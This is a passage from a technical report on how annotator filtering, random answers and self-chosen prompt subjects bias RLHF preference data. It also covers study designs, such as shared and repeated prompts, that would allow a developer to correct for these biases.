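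Removing annotators can also change the demographic mix. If 40% of one group and 60% of another fail a consistency test, an evenly split pool becomes 60/40, and the developer must recalculate the weights. The mix would probably have changed little in the harm ratings, because age, gender, education, politics and the other recorded traits barely predicted the ratio. But if a filter makes the pool stricter within each demographic cell, weighting cannot correct for that, just as it could not correct for screening annotators for agreement with researchers.

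Leaving random answers in the data causes a different error. Suppose two groups of equal size would choose A 70% and 30% of the time if everyone answered carefully, but half of the second group's answers are coin flips. The second group will then choose A 40% of the time. With perfect weights, the average is 55% and the reward gap is 0.20, although careful answers would have split evenly. Weighting correctly estimates the labels the population would give, but those labels understate the second group's preference against A.

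Instead of removing inconsistent annotators, a developer can reduce their influence. Liu and colleagues describe a model that includes a scale for each annotator:

P(annotator i prefers A) = σ(s_i × (r_A − r_B))

When s_i is near zero, the annotator's choices are nearly random and have little effect on the scores. The estimate of s_i is very uncertain for a person with few labels, so a multilevel model would shrink it toward the pool average, as MRP does with small cells. Developers can treat slider ratings similarly by shrinking the estimates of each person's average rating and spread. But someone who sincerely disagrees with the shared scores will also get a low s_i. Developers need either separate scores for different groups or repeated questions to distinguish dissent from guessing.

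Working conditions might also affect annotators' choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this is plausible and testable but does not measure the effect. If all annotators work under the same conditions, reweighting their responses by demographics cannot show what they would choose under different ones.

### When annotators write their own prompts

Groups with identical preferences can appear to disagree if they ask about different subjects. Suppose everyone prefers the shorter of two responses 70% of the time on factual questions and 40% of the time on personal advice. Group 1 asks factual questions 80% of the time and group 2 only 20%. Group 1 then chooses the shorter response 64% of the time, and group 2 chooses it 46% of the time. If group 1 makes up 80% of the pool, reweighting the two groups equally lowers the overall figure from 60% to 55%, entirely by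 changing the mix of questions.

A leaderboard based on these votes would change for the same reason. An ideal reward model would not, because it scores responses to each prompt separately. But it would still give too little weight to a group's preferences on subjects that group rarely raises. Suppose the weights give the two groups equal weight across the whole dataset, but group 1 supplies 90% of the weighted comparisons about religion. If group 1 chooses response A 70% of the time on one of these prompts and group 2 would choose it 30% of the time, the model learns a rate of 66% instead of 50%.

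The developer could calculate separate weights for each subject. On religion, these would multiply group 1's influence by 0.56 and group 2's by 5. If the comparisons had equal weight beforehand, this would cut the effective sample size to 36% of the actual number of comparisons. The developer would also have to assume that the few members of group 2 who bring up religion have the same views on it as the rest of their group. Bailey's survey gives some reason to doubt this, since people willing to discuss politics seemed to differ from others in the same party.

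### Designs that would permit a correction

Shared prompts would separate differences in preference from differences in subject. Suppose 1,000 annotators make 100 comparisons each. If 20 of each annotator's comparisons come from a common set of 200 pairs, each pair gets 100 judgments on average, and 80,000 comparisons remain for other prompts. The developer should assign the shared pairs at random, so that annotators cannot choose the subjects they care about. The Community Alignment dataset already has many shared prompts.

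Repeated prompts would show how often people change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, adding 5% to a set of 10,000 labels costs $250 on top of $5,000. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, which at those rates requires roughly 200 to 400 labels per person. Most PRISM participants supplied far fewer. But 1,000 annotators with five repeats each would provide 5,000 repeated comparisons, enough to check whether one large group answers less consistently than another. Reversing the order of the two responses in some repeats would also identify people who tend to pick whichever comes first.

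The developer also needs a record of everyone it invited, including their known traits, the payment they were offered, and whether they opened the invitation, declined, failed a test or quit. If it varied the payment randomly, it could then use the payment as an instrument for participation. A developer that buys labels from a vendor would have to ask for these records in its contract.
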